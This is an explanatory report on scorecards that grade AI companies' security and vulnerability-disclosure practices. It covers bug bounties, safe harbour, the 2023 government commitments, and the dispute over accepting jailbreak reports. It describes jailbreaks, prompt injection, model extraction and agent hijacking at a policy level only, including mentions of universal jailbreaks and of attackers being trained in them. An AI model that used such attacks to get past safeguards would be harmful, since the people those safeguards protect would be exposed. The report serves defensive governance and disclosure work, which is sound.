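# Scoring rubrics for comparing AI companies' security and vulnerability-response practices

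## What these scorecards grade and where they came from

A security scorecard for AI companies is a published table that grades several developers on the same practices. It covers how they protect their systems from intrusion and theft, how outsiders can report flaws, and what the companies do with those reports. Researchers and campaign groups have published such scorecards since at least 2023. Each one uses a rubric, the written rules for what earns each score. The rubric is divided into indicators, each covering one practice, such as having a public channel for vulnerability reports. Each indicator has a criterion, the test that evidence must pass to earn the points.

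### A scorecard from February 2024

A small scorecard that Adam Jones wrote in a personal capacity shows the whole procedure. In 2023 the American and British governments obtained voluntary safety promises from the main AI developers, including promises about accepting reports of flaws. In February 2024 Jones checked how well the companies were keeping these promises by reading each company's reporting process and sending test reports to see whether it worked, then gave each company a mark out of 20.

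| Company | Score out of 20 | Commitments made |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | US (July 2023) |
| NVIDIA | 20 | US (September 2023) |
| Google DeepMind | 18 | UK |
| Microsoft | 18 | US (July 2023), UK |
| Inflection | 16 | US (July 2023), UK |
| Meta | 14 | US (July 2023), UK |
| Anthropic | 13 | US (July 2023), UK |
| Cohere | 12 | US (September 2023) |
| OpenAI | 12 | US (July 2023), UK |
| Salesforce | 9 | US (September 2023) |
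| Adobe | 6 | US (September 2023) |
| Amazon | 6 | US (July 2023), UK |
| IBM | 5 | US (September 2023) |
| Palantir | 5 | US (September 2023) |
| Scale AI | 4 | US (September 2023) |
| Stability AI | 1 | US (September 2023) |

The mean was 11.2 and the median was 12. Google has two rows because the parent company made the American commitments and its lab, Google DeepMind, made the British ones.

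Jones thought these marks were low given how little a good one required. A company that listed a contact email address and responded to queries would have scored 17, enough for fifth place. Twelve of the sixteen companies scored less. Yet Jones found a simple press email address for every company within minutes, which suggests that the companies could run an open inbox when they had a commercial reason to.

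The companies did much better at handling flaws in their ordinary software than flaws in their AI models. Those that used a combined procedure for both scored better than the rest. Jones tentatively suggested that the older software processes had been used more, or that companies took them more seriously. Of the two companies with full marks, NVIDIA had an unusually clear contact point for reports about models, and Google also paid for such reports.

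An address and a reply were worth 17 points, which left at most three for anything else, so the score mainly measured whether an outsider could reach the company and get an answer. That is worth knowing, and few people had checked it by writing to the companies. But a reply to a test report is weak evidence of how the company would handle a serious flaw.

### Flaws in the software and flaws in the model

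A cybersecurity vulnerability is a flaw in a company's software, accounts or infrastructure that an attacker could exploit, such as a login check that someone can bypass or a bug that lets one customer read another's data. A model vulnerability is a safety or security flaw in the AI model's behaviour. An attacker often needs only an ordinary account and a cleverly worded request to exploit it.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) has a list of model vulnerabilities that a company's reporting process could accept, and it is a broad one:

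- jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block
- prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model text containing instructions of the attacker's own
- attacks that extract private information, for instance from training data or other users' conversations
- ways of using the model to cause harm that the developer has not yet dealt with
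- cases where the model departs substantially from what its users intend
- poisoning, meaning tampering with the training data to make the model worse
- bias and discrimination
- poor performance in a particular use, such as a healthcare chatbot that gives patients wrong information

A company may have an excellent process for the second item but offer no way to report the seventh, so "accepts reports of model vulnerabilities" is an ambiguous scoring criterion.

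The British guidance gives two reasons why software security practices do not carry over simply to AI models. First, engineers can usually find the code behind a conventional bug, change it and confirm that the attack no longer works, but it may be unclear how to fix a flaw in a model at all. Users kept finding new jailbreaks after developers patched earlier ones. Second, it is harder to specify in advance what counts as a vulnerability in a model, so a company that promises to pay for valid reports may not know which reports qualify.

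People dispute how much weight the first reason deserves. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because the fixes take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. No developer could meet a rubric that expects them to fix every reported jailbreak quickly if Google is right. But if its critics are right, slow fixes mostly reflect developers' priorities, and a grader can reasonably mark them down.

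The same article gives good reason to treat the 2024 marks as out of date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product feedback button, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method behind a harmful response. Google had scored 20 out of 20 in February 2024. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Jones defined model vulnerability to include much more than jailbreaks, but it would now be badly wrong to cite the old score as proof of a working jailbreak channel.

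### How a report reaches a company

Graders usually look first for a vulnerability disclosure policy, a public statement of how outsiders may report flaws, what is in scope and what the company will do. In a study of 264 AI vendors for USENIX Security 2026, Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% had one that mentioned AI risks, which is fewer than a third of the vendors with a policy.

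A bug bounty goes further and pays outsiders for valid reports. Later in 2023, Google extended its existing bounty programme to attacks specific to generative AI, and its *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* tied the change to the company's promise at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched for bypassing safeguards. The two bodies also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security first.

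A bounty also doesn't guarantee openness. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get consent before publishing their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. Anyone could submit without signing such an agreement, and could publish after settling the timing with the company. A rubric that gives a point for "has a bug bounty" would credit the closed programmes but not the open one, because it is unpaid.

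Researchers also need safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers. This matters especially for AI models, because testing a safeguard means asking for output that the usage policy forbids. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which draws on a study of seven leading developers, describes companies blocking safety research through restrictive terms of service or suspending researchers who report flaws. A safe harbour that only rules out legal action would still let a company suspend a researcher's account.

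Coordinated disclosure governs when other people learn of a reported flaw. The finder tells the affected company privately, the company gets some time to repair the flaw, and publication follows. The policy institute interface defines the practice more broadly, as all the relevant parties working together to reduce the risks of a vulnerability through disclosure. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has accepted reports and coordinated repairs between vendors since 1988. Its *CVD Guide* says that most vendors and researchers in traditional computing have settled into a reasonable routine for coordinated disclosure.

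Delaying publication of a flaw protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. That incentive is less reliable for AI models. The UK government advised that public reporting may not be justified where a flaw would take very long to fix or cannot be fixed. This is sensible for public safety, but it removes the deadline in the very cases where a company least wants to do the work.

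Researchers also often have more than one company to notify, since the same jailbreak may work on several developers' models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes researchers who report nothing, or who tell one developer while others remain exposed. A scorecard that separately grades how each company handles the reports it receives will miss this problem, because every company could respond perfectly to those reports while other affected developers hear nothing.

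### What the companies promised in 2023

Graders need a standard that companies can't dismiss as the grader's own taste, and two governments supplied one in 2023. The American standard came first, in July, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two of the eight concern security.

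The third commitment is to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who steals them has the model. The signatories agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment. This commitment is more specific than most of the text. However, an outsider cannot check it by sending an email, which is how Jones checked the reporting channels, so a grader depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

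In the fourth commitment, the companies promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. The commitment does not require them to answer reports and sets no time limit, and a single contest would satisfy its literal wording.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. That day's White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the fourth commitment more broadly, as helping third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities, and refers to "a robust reporting mechanism" through which companies would find and fix flaws quickly. A grader using the fact sheet would therefore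 check for a working reporting channel, while one using the full commitments would check for a bounty or prize. Jones quoted the full commitment but mostly graded the channel. One reader replied that the scorecard should have tracked bounties too, a fair objection at least on the American wording.

The commitments' scope was another difficulty. Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any then released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House changed this for the September group to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version covered models already on the market. A company with a low mark in February 2024 could have cited the clause to argue that it owed no bounty yet. That argument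 would have been legalistic, but a grader who accuses a company of breaking its word should be ready for it.

Jones's marks also differ between the two groups, averaging 14.1 for the seven July signatories and 7.8 for the eight September ones, or 6.0 without NVIDIA. This gap may reflect the kinds of companies in each group rather than any effect of signing early. The July group consisted of prominent developers of large models, while the September group included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce that mostly sell other software and may have had less reason to build a reporting process for models.

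The British standard followed on 27 October 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November. The UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued guidance to help people read them. On vulnerabilities, it recommended a process for managing them, clear and public ways for outsiders to report flaws in models, and protocols for coordinated disclosure. It added that reporting policies must be publicly accessible and "function effectively". Neither government came closer than this to inviting someone to test a reporting channel by submitting a report.

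The guidance also mentions safe harbour, but under security controls, where the subject is product security, and does not repeat it in the part on model vulnerabilities. A company could therefore follow all the reporting advice yet leave people who test for jailbreaks without legal protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still complaining about roughly this situation in 2026.

The guidance was optional. The government described it as a potential menu, not policy that companies must enact. Each company also answered in its own words, and an answer could miss the question. The government had asked how outsiders could report flaws to the company, but Anthropic's three-paragraph *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* contains nothing concrete on that. It describes a pilot process for AI developers to disclose risks to one another, and commits the company to experimenting and sharing what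 it learns. A grader can fairly say that this answer falls short of the recommended practice, but not that Anthropic broke a promise to follow it.

### Grading the replies to the UK

A Cambridge-led group turned the guidance into a scorecard almost immediately. In their 2023 rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 recommended practices and compared them with the policies that six companies had published at the government's request. Fifteen people scored the policies, and at least two people checked each score. A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. On the group's letter-grade scale, Anthropic's total was a B and Meta's was an F.

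The percentages look more precise than they are. Out of 84 points, 75% is 63 and 74% is 62, so one point, the difference between a "maybe" and a "meets" on a single item, separated Google DeepMind and Microsoft from OpenAI. The reviewers invited criticism and put their spreadsheet online so that readers could try other scores.

The reviewers were also grading documents, so a company could lose points for controls it had but didn't describe. This may have happened to Anthropic, which lost most of its points on controls over training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which led the reviewers to suspect that the wording was too broad. A practice that every company meets raises all their totals equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

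Vulnerability reporting hardly affected the result. It accounted for three of the 42 practices, or 6 of the 84 points, so a company could have scored zero on all three and still finished with 93%, an A. This helps to explain why Meta, last of the six here, beat top-placed Anthropic by 14 points to 13 when Jones looked at reporting alone a few months later. Meta had lost most of its points on security controls and preventing misuse, which are separate from whether a company answers reports. The reviewers connected those losses with its practice of releasing model weights openly.

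Later graders have used other kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories on what the companies had published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) added a company survey and outside reviewers. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, has its own leaderboard. The main scorecards compare as follows.

| Who made it | Date | Companies | Kind of evidence |
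|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | 2023 | 6 | Safety policies published at the UK government's request |
| Jones | February 2024 | 16, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately | Reporting processes, and replies to test reports |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2025 | 7 | Company survey and the judgement of outside reviewers |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2025 | 16 | Material published by the companies, up to 31 December 2024 |

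## Choosing the companies and the practices to grade

Jones's 2024 scorecard assessed whether an outsider can report a flaw to a company and get a reply, and most of its other features followed from that question. A grader who instead starts by listing companies and good practices can end up with a total that doesn't measure anything readers want to know.

Different readers have different questions. A firm buying an AI product wants to know whether an attacker could reach its data through that product, and how fast the developer would fix the flaw. A regulator may care more about theft of model weights. A researcher who has just found a jailbreak wants to know where to report it, whether the company might sue, and when they can publish.

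These readers could reasonably rank the same companies differently. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The increase should reassure a buyer, but it doesn't help a researcher who has found a jailbreak, because OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the separate public bounty for safety flaws that it opened in March (OpenAI, 2026). Combining the two results into a single total would suit neither reader.

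### Company, division or product

Scorecards usually list companies, but companies often set different terms for different products. Google, for example, sorts its AI products into three tiers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as AI Studio.

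Some programmes cover a single model. Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with attacks on computers, covers only Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for biological jailbreaks applied to GPT-5.5 in one application, Codex Desktop, according to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic would earn the point for an open cyber jailbreak programme if the criterion requires coverage of only one model, but not if it requires coverage of every current model.

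Divisions, mergers and programme changes can also lead graders to miss a company's reporting channels. In a contact file that ran until June 2026, xAI directed reports of product flaws to a bounty programme under the name X, and reports of jailbreaks to a separate safety address. A grader who looked for the bounty only under xAI's name could have missed it. Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme in May 2026 and redirected reporters to its paid bounty, so a grader with an old link could wrongly record that the company has no open channel.

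The company is usually the best unit for a public scorecard, because it makes the promises and can change them, but a buyer needs marks for the product on offer. A grader who scores companies should still name the product or model behind each mark, and should give a subsidiary its own row only if it runs its own reporting process.

### Which companies to compare

An indicator is useful only if the companies being compared differ on it, so the sample and the indicators have to suit each other. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) has the largest sample so far, with 264 vendors. The researchers started from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine kinds of AI product, and merged the entries so that each company appeared once. Gartner has a commercial reason to keep the lists complete, because its customers use them to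 choose suppliers. The researchers left out firms that only put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. The sample still includes Tripadvisor and Priceline as well as OpenAI and Google.

They then looked for each vendor's reporting channel in the standard contact files that websites publish, on the main bounty platforms, and in web search results. They found nothing for 96 vendors (36%), not even a security email address. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. Of the whole sample, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 21 vendors gave only a contact address.

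The averages hide large differences between kinds of company. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms. Across the sample, 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, compared with 48% of model providers. "Has a reporting channel" would therefore be a good indicator for the full sample but nearly useless in a table of five frontier developers, because most of them would pass.

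Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Share | What the vendors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive clarification | 46 | 17% | 9 actively encourage reports of AI flaws; 29 add AI flaws or products to an ordinary policy; 8 keep AI flaws out of the main programme but offer another address |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | 66 have policies with no AI content; 49 use a bounty platform whose submission form has categories for AI flaws |
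| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | 96 have no channel; 7 refuse reports of AI flaws |

The proactive vendors and the seven that refuse total 53, but the researchers count only 48 vendors that mention AI vulnerabilities, so the category boundaries must be slightly imprecise.

Turning the profiles into grades would be a mistake. Google is among the nine active supporters although it excludes jailbreaks, while OpenAI is among the eight that use another address. A policy that doesn't mention AI also doesn't show that the company refuses to fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI content in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The restrictive group includes both companies that nobody can contact and companies such as Nubank, a bank that takes ordinary security reports and described its exclusion of AI applications as temporary.

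### From policy elements to candidate indicators

A grader can start a list of practices from companies' existing policies. Piao and colleagues collected 168 policy documents and sorted the text into 15 elements. They began with twelve from an earlier academic framework, split its legal element into compliance requirements and safe harbour, and added contact channels and service commitments. The last column below restates each element as something a grader could score. The percentages are shares of existing policies, so they exclude the 96 vendors that had none.

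| Policy element | Policies that don't mention AI | Policies that mention AI | Candidate indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact channel | 100% | 100% | Gives outsiders a working way to send a report |
| Company statement | 92% | 100% | None |
| Submission guidelines | 76% | 79% | Explains what a report must contain |
| Reward evaluation | 56% | 69% | Publishes how it sets payments |
| Systems in scope | 49% | 88% | Names the models and AI products that outsiders may test |
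| Systems out of scope | 38% | 50% | None |
| Eligible flaws | 42% | 56% | Lists the model vulnerabilities it accepts |
| Ineligible flaws | 41% | 79% | Gives another address for the flaws it excludes |
| Prohibited actions | 51% | 60% | Bans harmful testing without banning tests of safeguards |
| Rules of engagement | 39% | 73% | Explains how to test AI products |
| Disclosure guidelines | 50% | 56% | Lets the finder publish after an agreed delay |
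| Service commitments | 31% | 65% | Commits to response times |
| Compliance requirements | 36% | 46% | None |
| Safe harbour | 18% | 67% | Promises no legal action over good-faith research |
| Participant restrictions | 28% | 38% | Takes reports from people it cannot pay |

Three policy elements yield no indicator. Nearly every policy has a statement that the company values security, which takes no effort to write. A list of systems out of scope helps researchers, but a longer list is hardly better. Among policies that didn't mention AI, three quarters of the compliance sections named no particular law and only required researchers to obey whatever laws applied.

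Counting elements would therefore be a poor way to score companies. A company that adds jailbreaks to its list of ineligible flaws gains an element but becomes less open. The researchers also assigned text to elements mainly by its headings, which is sensible for mapping a policy but reveals little about the content under each heading. The service commitments they found, for example, ranged from a fixed 90 days to a promise to reply as soon as possible.

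Safe harbour looks like the most useful element for telling companies apart, because its frequency differs by nearly 50 percentage points between policies that mention AI and those that don't. Companies with fuller policies were more likely to mention AI in the first place, so the gap doesn't show that thinking about AI leads a company to protect researchers. A quarter of model providers had all 15 elements, compared with 6% of companies overall.

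Existing policies also lag behind known threats. Researchers published the first attack for extracting a model in 2016, but no vendor in the sample expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. A grader who relied only on policies would have had no reason to list model extraction during those seven years. The policies change quickly too. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025.

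### Which flaws companies accept

The researchers recorded which flaws each company accepted or excluded in the 48 policies that mention AI. Two of the researchers first coded 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
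| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but the counts make it 14%.

These shares are easy to misquote because each one covers only the policies that mention the flaw. Three policies accept jailbreak reports, which is 27% of the 11 that mention jailbreaks, 6% of the 48 policies and about 1% of the 264 vendors. Saying that 27% of AI vendors accept jailbreak reports would overstate the documented figure by a factor of about 24. The true figure may be above 1%, though, since some vendors that don't mention jailbreaks might still accept a report.

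Companies usually accept a flaw when its definition names a familiar security harm, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. Flaws that the researchers classed this way had a 91% acceptance rate. Companies are warier of flaws defined by the technique or the model's output, so the same attack can be in scope under one description and out of scope under another. Google's October 2025 terms explicitly exclude prompt injection, but SecurityWeek reports that Google pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive information, which prompt injection can do. OpenAI accepts prompt injection if an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, a model that acts on the user's behalf, at least half the time.

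The indicator for prompt injection should therefore be defined by the attack's consequence. Graders should check whether the company accepts reports of attacks that make its model leak a user's data or act against that user. That wording treats Google and OpenAI alike, which seems right. OpenAI's grade should carry a note about its 50% rule, because an attack that works one time in ten could still do great damage if the attacker can try it on thousands of people.

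### The dispute over jailbreaks

Google set out its case in December 2024. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the reward programme:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, so its impact on users is hard to assess.
- Google rewards whoever reports a bug first, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same.
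- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

They acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking Google to include them in the programme. Google still excluded jailbreaks when it relaunched the programme in October 2025, and continued to direct people to the feedback tools inside its products.

The point about sessions holds only if the user is the person at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are worried about the people outside the session whom a user might hurt. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and planning attacks.

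Duplicate reports are a problem mainly when deciding whom to pay. Google could accept reports without paying for them, or pay only for jailbreaks that meet a high bar. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* does the latter. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a general technique that works across a wide range of prompts. To qualify, the jailbreak must also draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions.

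The third reason is the strongest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but some of their own evidence supports Google's position. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. So many severe flaws make reporting more urgent, but they also make it less likely that fixing them one at a time will ever eliminate them. Still, companies accept reports of bugs in ordinary software, even though it never runs out of them either.

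Grading severity is becoming easier too. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Together the scores set a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 regardless of its other scores. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google and other companies worked with Anthropic on the scale, which makes it harder for Google to maintain that nobody can assess a jailbreak's impact. The scale doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

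Google has good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify giving someone who finds a dangerous one no practical way to describe it to the company. A fair rubric would have separate indicators for accepting severe jailbreak reports and for paying for them, and wouldn't penalise a company for rejecting reports of jailbreaks that only make a chatbot swear.

### Who accepts jailbreak reports

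The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index included an early indicator of this kind, recording what bounties, if any, seven companies offered for model vulnerabilities. Only Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks. Google DeepMind rewarded some attacks on models but not jailbreaks, and Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security flaws. OpenAI had given safety researchers early access to models without announcing payments, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI offered nothing.

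By August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave counted the developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in having one. Their count depends on what qualifies as a route. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also had a safety address, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when using it in October 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also wrote that researchers outside the invited bounties had nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning biological or chemical weapons. That claim seems too strong for Anthropic. Its public bounty terms of May 2026 ruled out rewards for jailbreaks but gave an email address for reporting them, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit biological threat information.

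The main programmes had these terms in their most recent published versions.

| Programme | What it covers | Who can take part | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks go to a separate address | Public, except people under US sanctions | Varies |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants, under a confidentiality agreement | $35,000 |
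| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Claude Fable 5 only | Public | None |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Flaws in software | Public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Public | Varies |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, for about three months | Accepted applicants with relevant experience, under a confidentiality agreement | $25,000 |
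| Google, AI reward programme | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or steal models; no jailbreaks | Public | $20,000 before any bonuses |

Top payments are public and numerical, which makes them appealing to grade, but companies may rarely pay them. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reported that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six flaws since July 2025, and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post gave as the likeliest explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but could not rule out stingy judging. A grader can't rule it out either, so it is safer to score whether a company pays at all.

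The changes since August 2026 have added money but haven't clearly added reporting channels. OpenAI's November increase was for flaws in its software. In October the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest gives jailbreakers a legitimate outlet, but neither Google nor Meta runs it as a reporting channel, so neither should earn a point for it.

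### Practices that don't apply to every company

Some practices are impossible for some companies. In the best-known argument about this, critics complained that the deployment criteria in AI Lab Watch, a 2024 scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, penalised developers that release their model weights for anyone to download.

Developers that release their models' weights could meet the first requirement by naming a risk-assessment result that would make them stop. But later criteria asked for safeguards such as identity checks on customers and enforcement against users who break the rules, which no developer can impose on people who run the model on their own machines. One critic added that these measures weren't worth their cost for the low-risk models of the time, and proposed giving credit for a credible plan to adopt them once models became dangerous.

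The scorecard's author agreed that the test had a flaw, though it would not have changed any company's score. The author suggested that a company should pass if it checked customers' identities, or if it showed it was ready to check them and named a reasonable threshold for starting. This is fairer, but it lets a company earn points by describing what it would do. One sensible limit from the discussion is that promises shouldn't count for the security of model weights, where a company should demonstrate actual protection.

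How a rubric scores practices that are impossible for a company can decide a ranking. Suppose a closed developer meets 7 of 10 indicators and an open-weight developer meets 6, and two of the four that the open-weight developer misses are impossible for it. The closed developer leads 70% to 60% if the rubric counts those two as failures, but the open-weight developer leads 75% to 70% if the rubric leaves them out of its total.

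| Treatment of impossible indicators | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 7 of 10 = 70% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Leave them out | 7 of 10 = 70% | 6 of 8 = 75% |

If a scorecard measures how conscientious each company is, it makes sense to leave out indicators that a company can't meet because it released its model's weights. But if it measures how well a model is protected against misuse, a missing control matters whatever the reason, and the developer chose to release the weights. A grader can leave these indicators out of the total and show the release decision in its own column, so that readers can see what the company gave up.

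This problem affects fewer indicators in a security scorecard than in AI Lab Watch. An open-weight developer can still guard weights it hasn't released, and the White House commitment covered only those. It can also accept jailbreak reports and apply fixes to its hosted service and next release, though not to copies that people have already downloaded.

By contrast, a company that builds on somebody else's model may be unable to fix a flaw in that model, but it can forward the report to the model's developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports or disclose which models they use and direct researchers to the right developer. A frontier developer that uses only its own models has no supplier to forward reports to, so this indicator shouldn't count against it.

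### Flaws that companies find in other firms' software

AI developers increasingly use their models to find flaws in other organisations' software, and publish policies on how they report these flaws. A hurried grader could mistake such a policy for one on reports the developer receives, since both are called coordinated disclosure.

Confusing the deadlines a company sets for other organisations with its commitments on its own systems could badly distort a mark for speed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for the organisations that receive its reports. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45 days, or sooner if a fix comes out. For flaws reported before then, the deadline is 90 days. For flaws in its own systems, Anthropic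 promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to act promptly, but it gives no number of days for a fix.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets a softer policy for disclosing flaws in other firms' software, leaving timelines open-ended by default while reserving the right to publish. It is not obvious which company deserves the higher mark, because a deadline puts pressure on a slow vendor, while an open timeline gives the volunteers who maintain much open-source software more time to fix flaws. How a company discloses flaws in others' software is worth studying, but it is weak evidence of how the company treats people who report flaws to it, so it belongs in a separate table.

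### A model list of indicators

The list below suits a public scorecard for readers who want to know how well each AI developer protects its systems and deals with flaws that outsiders find. Graders judge each company on its most widely used AI product unless the indicator specifies something else. A grader working for a buyer would keep most of the indicators in the first and third groups and add checks on the particular product. A grader working for researchers could drop the two indicators on model weights.

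| Group | Indicator | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Security process | Restricts staff access to unreleased model weights | Companies that train models |
| Security process | Runs a programme to detect insider threats to those weights | Companies that train models |
| Security process | Accepts reports of cybersecurity vulnerabilities from the public | All |
| Security process | Pays for valid reports of cybersecurity vulnerabilities | All |
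| Security process | Offers safe harbour for good-faith security research | All |
| Model-vulnerability process | Names the models and AI products that outsiders may test | All |
| Model-vulnerability process | Accepts reports of attacks that make a model leak a user's data or act against the user | Companies whose models handle user data or take actions |
| Model-vulnerability process | Accepts reports of severe jailbreaks from people outside its invited programmes | Companies that train models |
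| Model-vulnerability process | Pays for at least one class of severe jailbreak | Companies that train models |
| Model-vulnerability process | Publishes the scale it uses to judge the severity of model vulnerabilities | Companies that train models |
| Model-vulnerability process | Protects good-faith testers of safeguards from legal action and account suspension | All |
| Model-vulnerability process | Lets finders tell other affected developers | All |
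| Response | Commits to a time limit for acknowledging reports | All |
| Response | Commits to a time limit for assessing reports | All |
| Response | Tells the reporter what it decided and whether it made a fix | All |
| Response | Forwards reports about a supplier's model to that supplier | Companies that use other firms' models |
| Response | Publishes figures on reports received and time to fix | All |

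## Writing criteria and scoring the evidence

Two people could easily score the practice "restricts staff access to unreleased model weights" differently. One might accept a general statement that the company limits access to its cloud servers, while the other might require a statement about the weights themselves. The criterion has to specify which evidence is enough. Wang and colleagues wrote criteria for the White House commitments of 2023 and published them with every score and the reason for it, so a reader can trace how they got from the wording of a promise to the final percentage.

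### From a promise to a test

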